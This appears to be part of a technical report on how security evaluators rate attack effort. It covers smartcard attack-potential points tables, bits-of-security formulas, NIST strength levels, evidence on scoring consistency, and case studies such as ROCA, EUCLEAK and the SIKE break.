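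A fixed date is a crude way to represent knowledge that spreads gradually. Just before that date, an attack's score may still include all the work that many people could already avoid. But a common date means two laboratories will treat the same old attack in the same way, which they might not do if each had to guess how many criminals had learned it.

The laboratory's deadline creates the opposite problem. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, and one to three for a product built on a certified chip. In practice an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. But the score covers the whole attack, as it does under the general method, so the evaluator may extrapolate from partial results.

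Suppose evaluators recover 2 of the 16 bytes of a secret key in three weeks, and repeated measurements show that every byte takes about the same time. The full key would take 24 weeks. Someone who repeated the attack on another card would have to recover that card's key the same way. Three weeks would score 3 points in identification and 6 in exploitation, while 24 weeks scores 6 and 10, so using the extrapolated time raises the total by 7 points.

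Evaluators may use the level for more than four months only if well-understood measurements or analysis show how the time grows. Intuition or a lucky success is not enough. Without that evidence, the highest level in the example would be more than one month, which scores 5 and 8 points. If the developer disputes an extrapolation that seems sound, the laboratory has to do extra testing outside the planned workload, so that the dispute does not take time from testing other attacks.

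PSA Certified (2022), a scheme for the chips in connected devices, uses the smartcard table directly and also allows extrapolation. Its laboratories have a fixed time for each evaluation, so they may test a quicker but more demanding version of an attack as a stand-in for the one with the lowest score. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) is a newer edition of the same guidance, and the scheme still uses fixed-time evaluations.

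ENISA also calls an attack "not practical" if it takes too long to be useful, and this overrides the points much as the "None" level does in the general table. Three to five years is a reasonable general limit, because card issuers normally replace a generation of cards in about that time. But the right limit depends on what the attacker wants. A week may be too long if the bank blocks lost cards within days, but a year-long attack may still be worthwhile if the card contains a key for the whole system.

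### Open samples and samples with known secrets

A laser attack has many settings, including the beam's width, energy, position on the chip and exact timing. The evaluator may have to try a huge number of combinations, and a well-designed card may disable itself when it detects an attack. The developer can give the laboratory an open sample to save time and cards.

An open sample of a chip lets the evaluator load and run any test software, and it may allow insecure settings that bypass protections in the built-in software. The chip's hardware stays the same. If the product is an application on a certified chip, the evaluator can load test applications without the usual protections but is not allowed to switch off the chip's own protections. Evaluators can find weak spots on the open sample, then attack the real product much more directly.

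A sample with known secrets is a card that keeps its protections on, but the evaluator knows or can choose a PIN or key that is normally secret. The evaluator can immediately check whether a recovered piece of the key is correct, stop after a few pieces and estimate how long the rest would take. Some attacks also need such a card for preparation, for example to train a machine learning model to recognise the key from the chip's power consumption.

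These samples help the laboratory a great deal, much as a model with its safeguards removed helps an AI evaluator. ENISA accepts that attackers might also get one by stealing it or bribing someone who has access. The sample therefore earns points according to how closely it is guarded.

| Level | How the developer controls open samples | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Hands them out without checks or a non-disclosure agreement | 0 |
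| Restricted | Gives them to other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 |
| Sensitive | Limits their number and shares them only with organisations that need them, under a specific contract and in a secure environment | 5 |
| Critical | Never lets them leave its own organisation | 9 |

Lending samples to an authorised laboratory does not lower the level, but a similar product on the market can if it has the same useful feature and fewer protections. ENISA calls this a sibling product. If anyone can buy the sibling but it is not publicly known to be a replacement for the open sample, the sample counts as restricted, to account for the effort of discovering this.

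The evaluator must calculate the score twice. The first calculation estimates the work of an attacker without any special samples. The second rates the work the laboratory did with such samples, or would have done if it had completed the attack, and adds the points for the samples. The evaluator normally uses the lower total.

In the laser example above, the attack without samples scores 17 points for identification and 10 for exploitation. With an open sample, the expert finds the weak spot in a few days and destroys hardly any cards.

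| Identification factor | Without open samples | Points | With open samples | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than one month | 5 | Less than one week | 2 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Expert | 5 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted | 2 | Restricted | 2 |
| Access to the target | Fewer than 100 samples | 2 | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 3 |
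| Subtotal before sample points | | 17 | | 12 |

The exploitation score stays at 10 in both calculations because the second attacker is not allowed to use open samples. The result then depends on how the developer guards those samples.

| Level of the open samples | Total with samples | Total without samples | Score that counts | The product resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 12 + 0 + 10 = 22 | 27 | 22 | Enhanced-Basic |
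| Restricted | 12 + 2 + 10 = 24 | 27 | 24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Sensitive | 12 + 5 + 10 = 27 | 27 | 27 | Moderate |
| Critical | 12 + 9 + 10 = 31 | 27 | 27 | Moderate |

With sensitive samples, the two calculations agree and the card passes at AVA_VAN.4. If the developer gives the same samples to any partner who signs a non-disclosure agreement, the total drops to 24 and the card fails at that level. The lower score is reasonable because more people could then take the shortcut. Guarding the samples more closely does not raise the score above 27, since an attacker can always do the work without them.

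ENISA expects the two totals to be close and asks for further analysis if they are not. A large gap may mean that the evaluator has underestimated how much the samples helped, and ENISA warns that a product could then fail unfairly. The laboratory has to justify each request for samples by describing the attack and estimating both scores, so that samples are not used merely for convenience. The certification body and the developer both have to agree.

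There is one exception to taking the lower total. The evaluator discards the calculation with samples and rates the attack as not practical if all of these conditions hold:

- The attack is not practical without the samples.
- The samples are not public.
- The developer formally declares that users cannot access the function in question on devices in the field.

In the smartcard table, "not practical" leads to a High rating, so the attack does not count against the product at any level. This can create a sharp boundary. If the developer plans to make 20,000 cards, an attack stops being practical when identification needs 1,025 of them. Suppose the open samples are restricted and the laser attack would destroy 1,000 cards without them. The calculation without open samples gives 28 points because access now scores 3. The calculation with them still gives 24, and the card fails at AVA_VAN.4.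 If the estimate were 1,100 cards, the exception would apply and the card would pass even at AVA_VAN.5.

An evaluator could hardly estimate the number of destroyed cards that precisely. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers may obtain samples by theft or bribery, because it ignores that possibility even when many partners have samples. If a rating depends on this exception, a careful reader would want the estimate behind "not practical" and the level at which the developer protects the samples.

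### Different points for another type of product

The EU has a separate table for hardware devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals. Their circuits sit inside an enclosure meant to keep out or detect intruders. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) also adds the identification and exploitation scores, but it uses different factors and points.

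| | Smartcards | Security boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Points for an expert (identification, exploitation) | 5, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Points for more than one month | 5, 8 | 5, 7 |
| Access to samples | Depends on the number | Depends on how fully they work and on the number |
| Window of opportunity | Not a factor | Up to 4, 5 |
| Open samples | Up to 9 in identification | Not a factor |
| Basic | 16–20 | 14–15.5 |
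| Enhanced-Basic | 21–24 | 16–24.5 |
| Moderate | 25–30 | 25–34.5 |
| High | 31 or more | 35 or more |

Evaluators also count time differently for security boxes. They count hours of labour, with 40 to a week, and divide the time by three when a machine runs unattended. A week of round-the-clock computing therefore scores about the same as a week of work by one person.

A total of 32 is rated High for a smartcard but Moderate for a security box, and a total of 20 is rated Basic for a smartcard but Enhanced-Basic for a security box. The points and ranges have to come from the same table, and a total means little unless the evaluator names that table.

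## Stating attack effort in bits of security

Evaluators need a points table because an attack on a product combines weeks, skills, documents and equipment, which have no common unit. An attack on a cipher consists mostly of computation, so cryptographers can count the work directly and state it as one number.

### From man-hours to a design principle

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the idea in a 1949 paper. According to Diffie (2015), both that paper and Shannon's 1948 paper on information theory grew out of a confidential report he wrote in 1945.

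Shannon defined the "work characteristic" of a cipher as the average work, measured for example in man-hours, needed to find the key from an intercepted message of a given length. The work falls and then levels off as the interceptor collects more text. A good cipher keeps this work high for as long as people use the same key, or at least delays the enemy until the information is out of date.

Shannon also showed why the number of keys can be a poor guide to how hard a cipher is to break. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, or 2^88. A machine trying a million keys a second would need about 6 trillion years on average to find the right one. (Shannon's figure was 3 trillion, because he used half the true number of keys.) Yet people solve these ciphers by hand for fun. By Shannon's estimate, counting how often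 each letter appears in a 200-letter message cuts the number of possible keys to about 2^47, because the most frequent symbols almost certainly stand for common letters such as E and T.

Shannon therefore wanted designers to maximise the minimum work that any attack would need. Resisting the standard methods was not enough, since codebreakers had often invented new ones for ciphers that did. He suggested that designers could gain confidence in a cipher either by describing the possible attacks in terms general enough to cover whatever an enemy might try, or by ensuring that breaking it was equivalent to solving a problem already known to be laborious.

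*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) applied the idea to computer security more widely. It listed eight design principles and two more from physical security that it said applied "only imperfectly" to computers. One of those two was work factor, which compares the work needed to get around a protection with the resources of a potential attacker. In this report's terms, this means comparing required effort with assumed effort.

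Their example is a password of four letters, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker who types each one at a terminal, at ten seconds per try, needs 53 days without a break to try them all. A large computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. The password's strength therefore depends on how quickly the attacker can make guesses.

Saltzer and Schroeder also saw where the work factor principle fails. Many protections are logically impossible to defeat by systematic attack, so an attacker can only wait for a hardware fault or search for an implementation mistake, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long either will take. Someone looking for a better scaffold for an AI model faces much the same uncertainty.

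### The formula

An attack can be cheap but unlikely to succeed, so a useful rating has to include both the cost and the chance of success. For attacks such as forging a digital signature, Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024), in *Bit Security*, give the standard definition:

bits of security = the minimum, over all attacks, of log2(T / ε)

Here T is the number of operations an attack takes and ε (epsilon) is its probability of success. If an attack takes 2^60 operations and has a 2^-20 chance of success, about one in a million, then T / ε = 2^60 / 2^-20 = 2^80, so the attack rates 80 bits.

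Dividing the work per attempt by the probability of success makes sense because an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt takes 2^60 operations and succeeds with probability 2^-20, then 2^20 attempts take 2^80 operations and give a 63% chance of at least one success. Reaching 99% takes 4.6 times as many attempts, which adds only about 2 bits.

Lee's *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* describes the two extremes that the formula treats as equal. For a 128-bit key, trying every key and guessing a single key both rate 128 bits. The table adds three invented attacks on the same cipher.

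| Attack | Cost T | Chance of success ε | log2(T / ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every key | 2^128 | 1 | 128 |
| Guess one key | 1 | 2^-128 | 128 |
| Invented attack A | 2^40 | 2^-50 | 90 |
| Invented attack B | 2^60 | 2^-20 | 80 |
| Invented attack C | 2^75 | 1/2 | 76 |

The cipher has 76 bits of security because that is the rating of attack C, the lowest-rated attack. Attack C takes far more work per attempt than A or B, but it usually succeeds within a few attempts.

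The formula assumes that every new attempt has an independent chance of success. Suppose attack B works only on the one key in a million that is weak. Repeating it against the same person is then pointless, so the attacker has to try other people. The 80 bits measure the effort needed to break somebody's key, which may be of little use to an attacker who wants a particular person's messages.

The formal definition takes the minimum effort over all possible attacks, including undiscovered ones. A figure based on the best known attack can therefore be too high but not too low, provided the effort for that attack is estimated correctly. A new attack can lower the figure sharply, as has happened to several schemes.

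Even in theory, an attack that exists differs from one that somebody knows. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, so some pairs of inputs, called collisions, must share an output. A tiny program that prints a collision almost instantly must therefore exist, but for a good hash function nobody knows how to write it. Under a strict reading of the definition, the function would have almost no security against collisions. Lee notes that cryptographers still debate whether and how to count attackers who are given this kind of help without having to compute it.

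Converting bits into time requires assuming a speed. The next table assumes that a machine tries 10^12 keys per second and has to try every possible key. On average, it would find the key in half that time.

| Bits | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 20 hours | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 | 38,000 years | 14 days |
| 112 | 1.6 × 10^14 years | 160 million years |
| 128 | 1.1 × 10^19 years | 1.1 × 10^13 years |

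DES, the US government's standard cipher from the 1970s, had a 56-bit key. Each additional bit doubles the work, so ten bits multiply it by about a thousand. If the speed in the table is a thousand times too low, 128 bits are still far out of reach, but the time for 80 bits on one machine falls from 38,000 years to 38. A rough estimate may therefore be useless when the margin is small.

### NIST's strength levels

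The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a few fixed strengths so that designers can combine algorithms of similar strength. The website *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* summarises the minimum sizes, in bits, from NIST's key-management guidance, SP 800-57 Part 1, Revision 5.

| Strength | Cipher | Modulus for RSA or discrete logarithms | Elliptic-curve key | Hash function, where collisions matter |
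|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | Triple DES with three keys | 2,048 | 224 | SHA-224 |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3,072 | 256 | SHA-256 |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7,680 | 384 | SHA-384 |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15,360 | 512 | SHA-512 |

There is also an 80-bit level for legacy use, with a 1,024-bit RSA modulus.

The key sizes differ because the best known attacks differ. For AES, the current standard cipher, nobody knows a method much better than trying all the keys, so the strength is about the same as the key length. The best general attack on an elliptic-curve key takes roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, so the key has to be twice as long as the strength. An attacker can break RSA, a public-key method, by factoring a large number called the modulus. Known factoring methods are much faster than trying every possible factor, and doubling the strength from 128 to 256 bits takes a modulus five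 times as long.

The strength can also depend on what the attacker wants. SHA-256 has a strength of 128 bits where collisions matter, such as in digital signatures, because finding a collision takes about 2^128 attempts. NIST accepts it at 256 bits for uses such as generating random numbers, where a collision does not help the attacker.

These sizes apply only if people use the algorithms properly. Orman and Hoffman's 2004 internet standards guidance, *Determining Strengths For Public Keys Used For Exchanging Symmetric Keys*, describes a user who stretches 86 random bits into a 128-bit key. An attacker can try the 2^86 possible starting values instead of the 2^128 possible keys, so the rest of the system only needs to match 86 bits.

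NIST took a different approach to algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. It defined five security categories by comparison with a familiar task.

| Category | Breaking the algorithm must be at least about as hard as |
|---|---|
| 1 | Finding an AES-128 key |
| 2 | Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function such as SHA-256 |
| 3 | Finding an AES-192 key |
| 4 | Finding a collision in a 384-bit hash function such as SHA-384 |
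| 5 | Finding an AES-256 key |

A draft of Revision 6 of *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) includes these categories. It was open for comment until 5 February 2026. The firm Encryption Consulting still lists Revision 5 as the current standard.

A comparison is easier to defend than a number because nobody knows how much a large quantum computer would cost to run. The number of bits also depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait. In principle, a large quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm to find a 128-bit key in about 2^64 steps, which suggests that AES-128 has only 64 bits of security. These steps must run one after another, so the search would take 585 years at a very generous billion steps a second. Splitting the search among 2^20 computers, about a million, would cut the time to seven months but raise the total work to 2^74 steps. The search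 would be only about a thousand times faster because each computer would still need 2^54 steps.

The categories let NIST leave this question open, because faster quantum computers would also help an attacker search for AES keys. But the categories depend on the reference algorithms staying hard to break. If somebody found a much better attack on AES-128, an algorithm could still belong in Category 1 and offer little protection.

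### Attacks that only tell two cases apart

In many attacks, the attacker only tries to tell two cases apart, rather than recover a key or a message. The attacker might try to tell whether an encrypted message is "yes" or "no", or whether a string of bits is truly random or comes from a generator. Random guessing succeeds half the time, so the success probability cannot be used directly in the formula above.

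Cryptographers long used the advantage over guessing instead. With a success probability of 51%, the advantage is 2 × 0.51 − 1 = 0.02. Lee shows that this leads to strange results for pseudorandom generators, which expand a short random seed into a longer string that should look random. For any generator with a 128-bit seed, some quick statistical test has an advantage of around 2^-64. The conventional formula then gives even an ideal generator only a little more than 64 bits of security, although an attacker who wanted the seed would have to try about 2^128 values.

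An attacker needs many more repetitions to make use of a small advantage. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, 2,500 flips give on average 25 more heads than a fair coin would, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. The number of flips needed to notice the bias grows with 1 divided by the square of the advantage. Here the advantage is 0.02 (51% heads minus 49% tails), and 1 / 0.02^2 is 2,500. Some cryptographers squared the advantage in the formula for bits of security, but this treats every attacker as if they were flipping a biased coin.

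Micciancio and Walter proposed a better definition in 2018. They allow the attacker to answer "don't know". If the attacker is right with probability r and wrong with probability w, the advantage is

(r − w)^2 / (r + w)

and the bits of security are the minimum of log2(T / advantage). Suppose two attackers each use 2^60 operations. The first always answers and is right with probability 1/2 + 2^-21. Then r − w is 2^-20, r + w is 1, and the advantage is 2^-40. This attack rates 100 bits. The second attacker answers only once in 2^20 attempts but is then always right, so r is 2^-20 and w is 0. The advantage is 2^-20, and the attack rates 80 bits.

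If the second attacker flipped a coin instead of answering "don't know", the two attackers would be right equally often. The 20-bit difference comes entirely from knowing which answers to trust. A single certain answer can be very useful, while an attacker with a tiny bias needs an enormous number of answers to draw a reliable conclusion.

Watanabe and Yasunaga later suggested another definition based on the cost of identifying the right case with a probability of at least 99%. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu prove that the two definitions are equivalent for this type of attack. Lee is not fully satisfied with either definition, because both apply only to games with a certain structure and give different ratings to some games that are essentially the same.

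Lee instead measures how much work an attacker must do before an observer can distinguish them from a player who learns nothing during the game. This definition is simple and covers more kinds of attack, but it assigns infinitely many bits of security to a 20-bit message authentication code that can be forged only by guessing, because no attacker can do better than a player who guesses. About one forgery attempt in a million would still succeed, and a bank might reasonably want a rating that reflects this. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu keep the standard formula for ordinary key recovery, so the dispute does not affect the worked example of 80 bits.

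### What counts as cost

Any value of T depends on the unit. An "operation" can mean testing one key, running one processor step or switching one logic gate. When NIST set up its post-quantum categories, it estimated that finding an AES-128 key takes about 2^143 gate operations. The same search takes 2^128 key trials. The 15-bit difference comes only from the choice of unit, so two ratings are comparable only if they use the same unit.

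Micciancio and Schultz-Wu use running time for simplicity and refer readers to Bernstein and Lange for a discussion of the alternatives. The choice of measure matters most when an attack needs a lot of memory. In an invented example, one attack takes 2^80 steps on processors with almost no memory, and another takes 2^70 steps but needs a table with 2^60 entries. Counting only steps, the second attack takes 10 bits less effort. But at 16 bytes per entry, its table fills 18 million one-terabyte drives, which the attacker has to buy and keep running.

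Multiplying the amount of hardware by the time it is in use accounts for this. Suppose each attack uses 2^30 processors and, very roughly, that a processor and a table entry cost the same. The first attack needs 2^30 units of hardware for 2^50 steps, a cost of 2^80. The second needs about 2^60 units for 2^40 steps, a cost of 2^100, so it is now 20 bits more expensive. The equal-cost assumption exaggerates the cost of memory, but even if a table entry cost a thousandth as much as a processor, the second attack would still be 10 bits more expensive.

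Attack effort can also be stated as energy. If a chip uses a ten-billionth of a joule to test a key, trying all 56-bit keys takes about 2 kilowatt-hours, less than a dollar's worth of electricity in most places. Trying all 128-bit keys would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 90 seconds. Using more machines would finish the search sooner but take the same energy. This makes energy a good unit for judging whether a very large search is possible, but it leaves out the price of the machines, which may matter more in a small search.

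### One cost spread over many breaks

The formula describes an attack on one target. An attacker with many targets may be able to do most of the work once and reuse it. Suppose many people encrypt the same known block of text, such as a standard file header, with their own 56-bit keys. An attacker could encrypt that block with every possible key and store the results. This takes 2^56 operations and about a million terabytes of storage, but afterwards the attacker can look up each person's key.

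In 1980, Martin Hellman found a compromise that needs much less storage. The attacker still performs about 2^56 operations in advance but keeps only about 2^37 entries, which fit on a few ordinary drives. Finding each key then takes roughly another 2^37 operations. At 10^12 operations a second, the preparation takes 20 hours, and each key takes a fraction of a second. If the attacker breaks a thousand keys, the average cost is about 2^46 operations per key. All of these figures are correct answers to the question of how hard the cipher is to break:

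| Question | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| How much work does the first key take? | 56 |
| How much work does each key take on average, out of a thousand? | 46 |
| How much work does one more key take once the table exists? | 37 |

Having many targets can reduce an attacker's work even without a stored table. If 2^40 people encrypt the same block with their own 128-bit keys, an attacker can compare each trial with all the encrypted blocks at once and should find one of the keys after about 2^88 trials. Each key still has 128 bits of security against an attacker who wants that particular key.

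Bernstein and Lange showed in 2013 that precomputation also causes a problem for the formal definition. They described attacks on several standard schemes rated at 128 bits, including AES-128, that usually succeed with far fewer than 2^128 operations but take an impractical amount of computation to prepare. The usual definition does not count this preparation, because the finished attack program exists mathematically whether or not anyone could produce it. Bernstein and Lange considered changing how effort is measured so that these attacks would no longer appear to take so little. For a practical rating, the simplest solution is to report the preparation separately.

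Smartcard evaluators score the effort for identification and exploitation separately. A single number of bits cannot show this distinction, so a careful rating also needs to state how many targets the attacker has and whether the effort includes preparation.

### Security proofs and bit counts

Cryptographers often call a scheme "provably secure". In most cases, the proof follows Shannon's second suggestion and gives a method for turning any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a named problem, such as factoring a large number. If nobody can solve that problem, nobody can break the scheme in the way the proof covers.

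The proof assumes that the problem is hard. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers requires a lot of computation, so the number of bits is based on the best method known. A provably secure scheme can therefore become insecure if someone finds a fast way to solve the problem, even though the proof is correct.

Proofs can also guarantee less security than the difficulty of the underlying problem suggests. Suppose the best known solution to the problem takes 2^128 operations, and the proof turns an attack on the scheme into a solution that takes 2^30 times as much work as the attack. If no faster solution exists, the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2^98 operations. If the best known attack on the scheme itself takes 2^128 operations, a designer could reasonably quote 98 bits, relying only on the problem being as hard as it looks, or 128 bits, relying also on nobody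 finding an attack that takes between 2^98 and 2^128 operations. Designers often accept the second assumption because the loss may be a weakness of the proof rather than of the scheme.

Some schemes have no such proof. NIST sets key sizes for RSA, one of the most widely used schemes, by the work needed to factor the modulus, but nobody has proved that an attacker has to factor it to read an encrypted message. RSA's rating therefore depends on nobody having found a fast way to factor or an easier attack that avoids factoring.

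## How well security ratings have held up

A rating is useful if two competent evaluators give the same attack about the same score, and if highly rated products and ciphers are harder to break than lower-rated ones. The public evidence on both points is patchy. The evidence on agreement comes mostly from a different kind of security score, and the evidence on resistance mostly from well-known failures.

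### Do evaluators agree?

Outsiders can't easily check whether two laboratories would score an attack the same way. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's review of how Common Criteria evaluations go wrong, notes that the laboratory's technical report, which contains the points, is not published. The public gets only the developer's Security Target and a certification report.

A large study of a related score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), gives some indirect evidence. Companies use CVSS to decide which software flaws to fix first. Scores run from 0 to 10 and measure how severe a flaw is, rather than how much effort an attack takes. But analysts produce them in much the same way as attack potential ratings. For CVSS, they choose a level for each of eight factors, and a formula turns the levels into a number.

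Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each participant rated four flaws from written descriptions. The flaws were of common types, but the researchers focused on factors that experienced users had called contentious, so participants probably disagreed more on these hard cases than they would on average.

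| Flaw | Question | Main answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious file opened in Adobe Acrobat | Is the attack local or over a network? | 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Malicious content opened in Google Chrome | Is the attack local or over a network? | 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Interception of an app's traffic | Can the attacker be on any network, or only a neighbouring one? | 60% any, 30% neighbouring | 0.75 |
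| Malicious code in a link | Does the victim have to do something? | 76% yes | 0.25 |
| Malicious code stored on a web page | Does the victim have to do something? | 58% yes | 0.02 |
| Five of these and other flaws | Does the damage spread beyond the faulty component? | 60% no, 40% yes | 0.04 to 0.08 |

An agreement of 1 means that everybody gave the same answer, and 0 is about what random answers would produce. The value of 0.75 seems high, because participants were about as divided on that question as on the others. Wunder and colleagues explain that their measure treats the levels as equally spaced steps. "Any network" and "neighbouring network" are adjacent levels, so a split between them counts as a small disagreement. The result therefore depends on the assumed distance between categories, and points tables rely on the same kind of assumption.

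Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again. The flaws had not changed, but 68% of these participants put at least one in a different severity band, such as high instead of medium. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band.

Years of experience did not measurably affect how often participants chose the officially correct level. Those who consulted the official documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read it. One participant admitted choosing a level arbitrarily to lower the score to what seemed right.

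Attack-potential scores should be more consistent than CVSS scores. The median CVSS assessment takes five minutes, while a Common Criteria laboratory may work on a product for months, has to justify each value in writing, and answers to a certification body. But a one-step difference in a single factor can change the verdict. In the network storage example above, the attack scored 18 points, and rating any one of the five factors a step harder let the device pass at AVA_VAN.4. If a second evaluator had an independent 10% chance of doing this for each factor and otherwise agreed with the first, the two would reach opposite verdicts 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). For an attack that scores 5 points, the same disagreements would hardly ever change the verdict.

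Italy's national cybersecurity agency has tried to predict attack potential from CVSS. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, used 20 flaws that the agency's laboratory had found and scored by both methods. They converted CVSS exploitability to attack-potential points along a straight line, with the most exploitable flaw CVSS allows at 0 points and the least exploitable at 24. The line gave the right attack-potential level for 12 of the 20 flaws, and four of the eight errors were too high and four too low. This is only a modest success, because always answering "Basic" would be right 40% of the time if the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 24, as the selection was meant to ensure.

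Malacario and colleagues' choice of flaws may be more informative than their result. They took all 20 from one evaluator because different evaluators in the same laboratory might have interpreted the factors differently. They did not measure this disagreement, but they recommend a user guide to make evaluators' judgements more consistent.

### Certified chips with old flaws

In October 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a software library for chips made by Infineon. To save time when generating RSA keys, the library picked prime numbers from a small, structured subset. Anyone could recognise this structure in the public key and use it to factor the modulus much faster than usual. Infosecurity Magazine's *ROCA Crypto Bug Compromises RSA Keys* quotes the researchers as saying that an attacker needed only the public key and no physical access to the device.

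According to *ROCA*, a web page by CRoCS, the Czech research group that discovered the flaw, devices certified at EAL5+ had contained it since at least 2012. EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4, and the plus sign means that the developer added further requirements, which for such chips usually include AVA_VAN.5. The flaw therefore went unnoticed for at least five years in products that were supposed to resist skilled and well-equipped attackers.

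The researchers estimated that breaking a vulnerable 2,048-bit key would take at most 141 years on one processor core, or $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing time. A 1,024-bit key would cost less than $100. At three billion steps a second, 141 years is about 2^64 steps, compared with about 2^112 for a properly generated 2,048-bit key, which has a strength of 112 bits. Hackaday's *Bad RSA Library Leaves Millions of Keys Vulnerable* (2017) reports that about 760,000 keys were confirmed vulnerable and that the true number could be hundreds of times higher. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for EU institutions, advised people to replace vulnerable keys and devices.

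EUCLEAK, published in September 2024, was another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software, but exploiting it required physical access to the chip. When the chip created a certain type of digital signature, one step of the calculation took slightly longer for some secret values than for others. Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab could recover the signing key by measuring this difference in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. He reported that the flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

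The attacker has to open the device, record its emissions for a few minutes and then run about a day of computation. The equipment cost roughly €10,000. Roche first studied a publicly sold programmable card with a similar chip, which ENISA would call a sibling product, to learn how the software behaved. The best-known affected product was the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025), the security company NCC Group says a request to duplicate the attack led it to take up this kind of work in late 2024.

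The two readings below are unofficial estimates of how EUCLEAK would score on the smartcard table, made for this text as illustrations. In each cell, the first number is for identification and the second is for exploitation.

| Factor | Low reading | Points | High reading | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than one month, then less than one day | 5 + 3 | More than four months, then less than one week | 6 + 4 |
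| Expertise | Expert, then proficient | 5 + 2 | Multiple experts, then expert | 7 + 4 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 + 0 | Public | 0 + 0 |
| Access to the target | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 + 0 | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 1 + 2 | Specialised | 3 + 4 |
| Open samples | Public | 0 | Restricted | 2 |
| Total | Resists Basic | 18 | Resists Moderate | 30 |

Both totals fall short of the 31 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires, so a product certified at that level would fail on either reading. But the totals are 12 points apart, and an evaluator could defend most of the choices behind either. For example, the equipment cost about as much as ENISA's limit for standard equipment, and classifying it as specialised adds 4 points. *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) from Swissbit, which makes affected login devices, says the attack takes advanced expertise in both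 electrical and cryptographic engineering, which supports the high reading for identification.

In both cases, the certificates were wrong because the evaluators had not found the attack and so could not score it. Scoring expertise or equipment more accurately would not have exposed either flaw.

Outsiders may find such flaws first because they have more time and a wider choice of methods. Ruiz Gualda (2009) argued this in a Common Criteria conference talk, *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*. A laboratory can do well when the product is used in a restricted environment, because inside knowledge and access matter more there. When anyone can buy the product and study it freely, a laboratory with limited resources has to compete with everyone else. Ruiz Gualda also objected that evaluators at the two lowest levels need not consult specific conference papers or university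 theses, which attackers can read whatever the level. The talk presented no scoring data, but ROCA and EUCLEAK both fit the argument.

Evidence that a protection worked can also be weaker than it looks. Patel describes a device that rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection. A recording of the exchange shows only encrypted traffic and then a closed connection, which doesn't prove that the device refused for the right reason, so a reader has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes. AI evaluators have a similar problem when a model fails a task and the log doesn't show whether the model lacked the ability or the tools were broken.

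Patel also points out that a certificate covers only one version of a product in one configuration, tested against the requirements in its Security Target, and is no guarantee that the product has no vulnerabilities. These limits explain many disappointments, such as learning that the developer left a popular feature out of the evaluation. They do little to excuse ROCA and EUCLEAK, because generating and protecting keys are central security functions of the affected chips.

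A few famous failures can't show how often high ratings fail, because certified chips that remain secure rarely get written about. *sec-certs* (2023) looked at Common Criteria certificates as a whole, using software to extract data from tens of thousands of certification documents and match the products with known flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. It found that some security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, which suggests that buyers can learn something about a product's security from the content of its evaluation.

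That correlation could have other explanations, though. Smartcards and network switches have different requirements, but they also attract different attackers, and their flaws are disclosed in different ways. A product that few outsiders can test will have few recorded vulnerabilities, however weak it is. A count made before September 2024, for example, would have missed EUCLEAK.

### Ciphers that became easier to break

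Cryptographers publish their schemes and the best attacks on them, so anyone can check whether a rating is still correct. Unlike SIKE, AES has kept almost all of its rated strength since NIST adopted it in 2001.

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers and based on an idea that cryptographers had studied since 2011. Its smallest version was meant for NIST's Category 1, the security level of AES-128. In early July 2022, NIST kept SIKE as a candidate for a future standard. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the smallest version's secret key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer.

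An hour at three billion steps a second is about 2^43 steps, while an exhaustive search for an AES-128 key takes 2^128 trials. The units differ, but not by nearly enough to explain a gap of 85 bits. The estimate had been reasonable for the attacks known at the time. But SIKE's users had to publish some extra information about their secret, and Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to exploit it, without needing faster computers or a larger budget.

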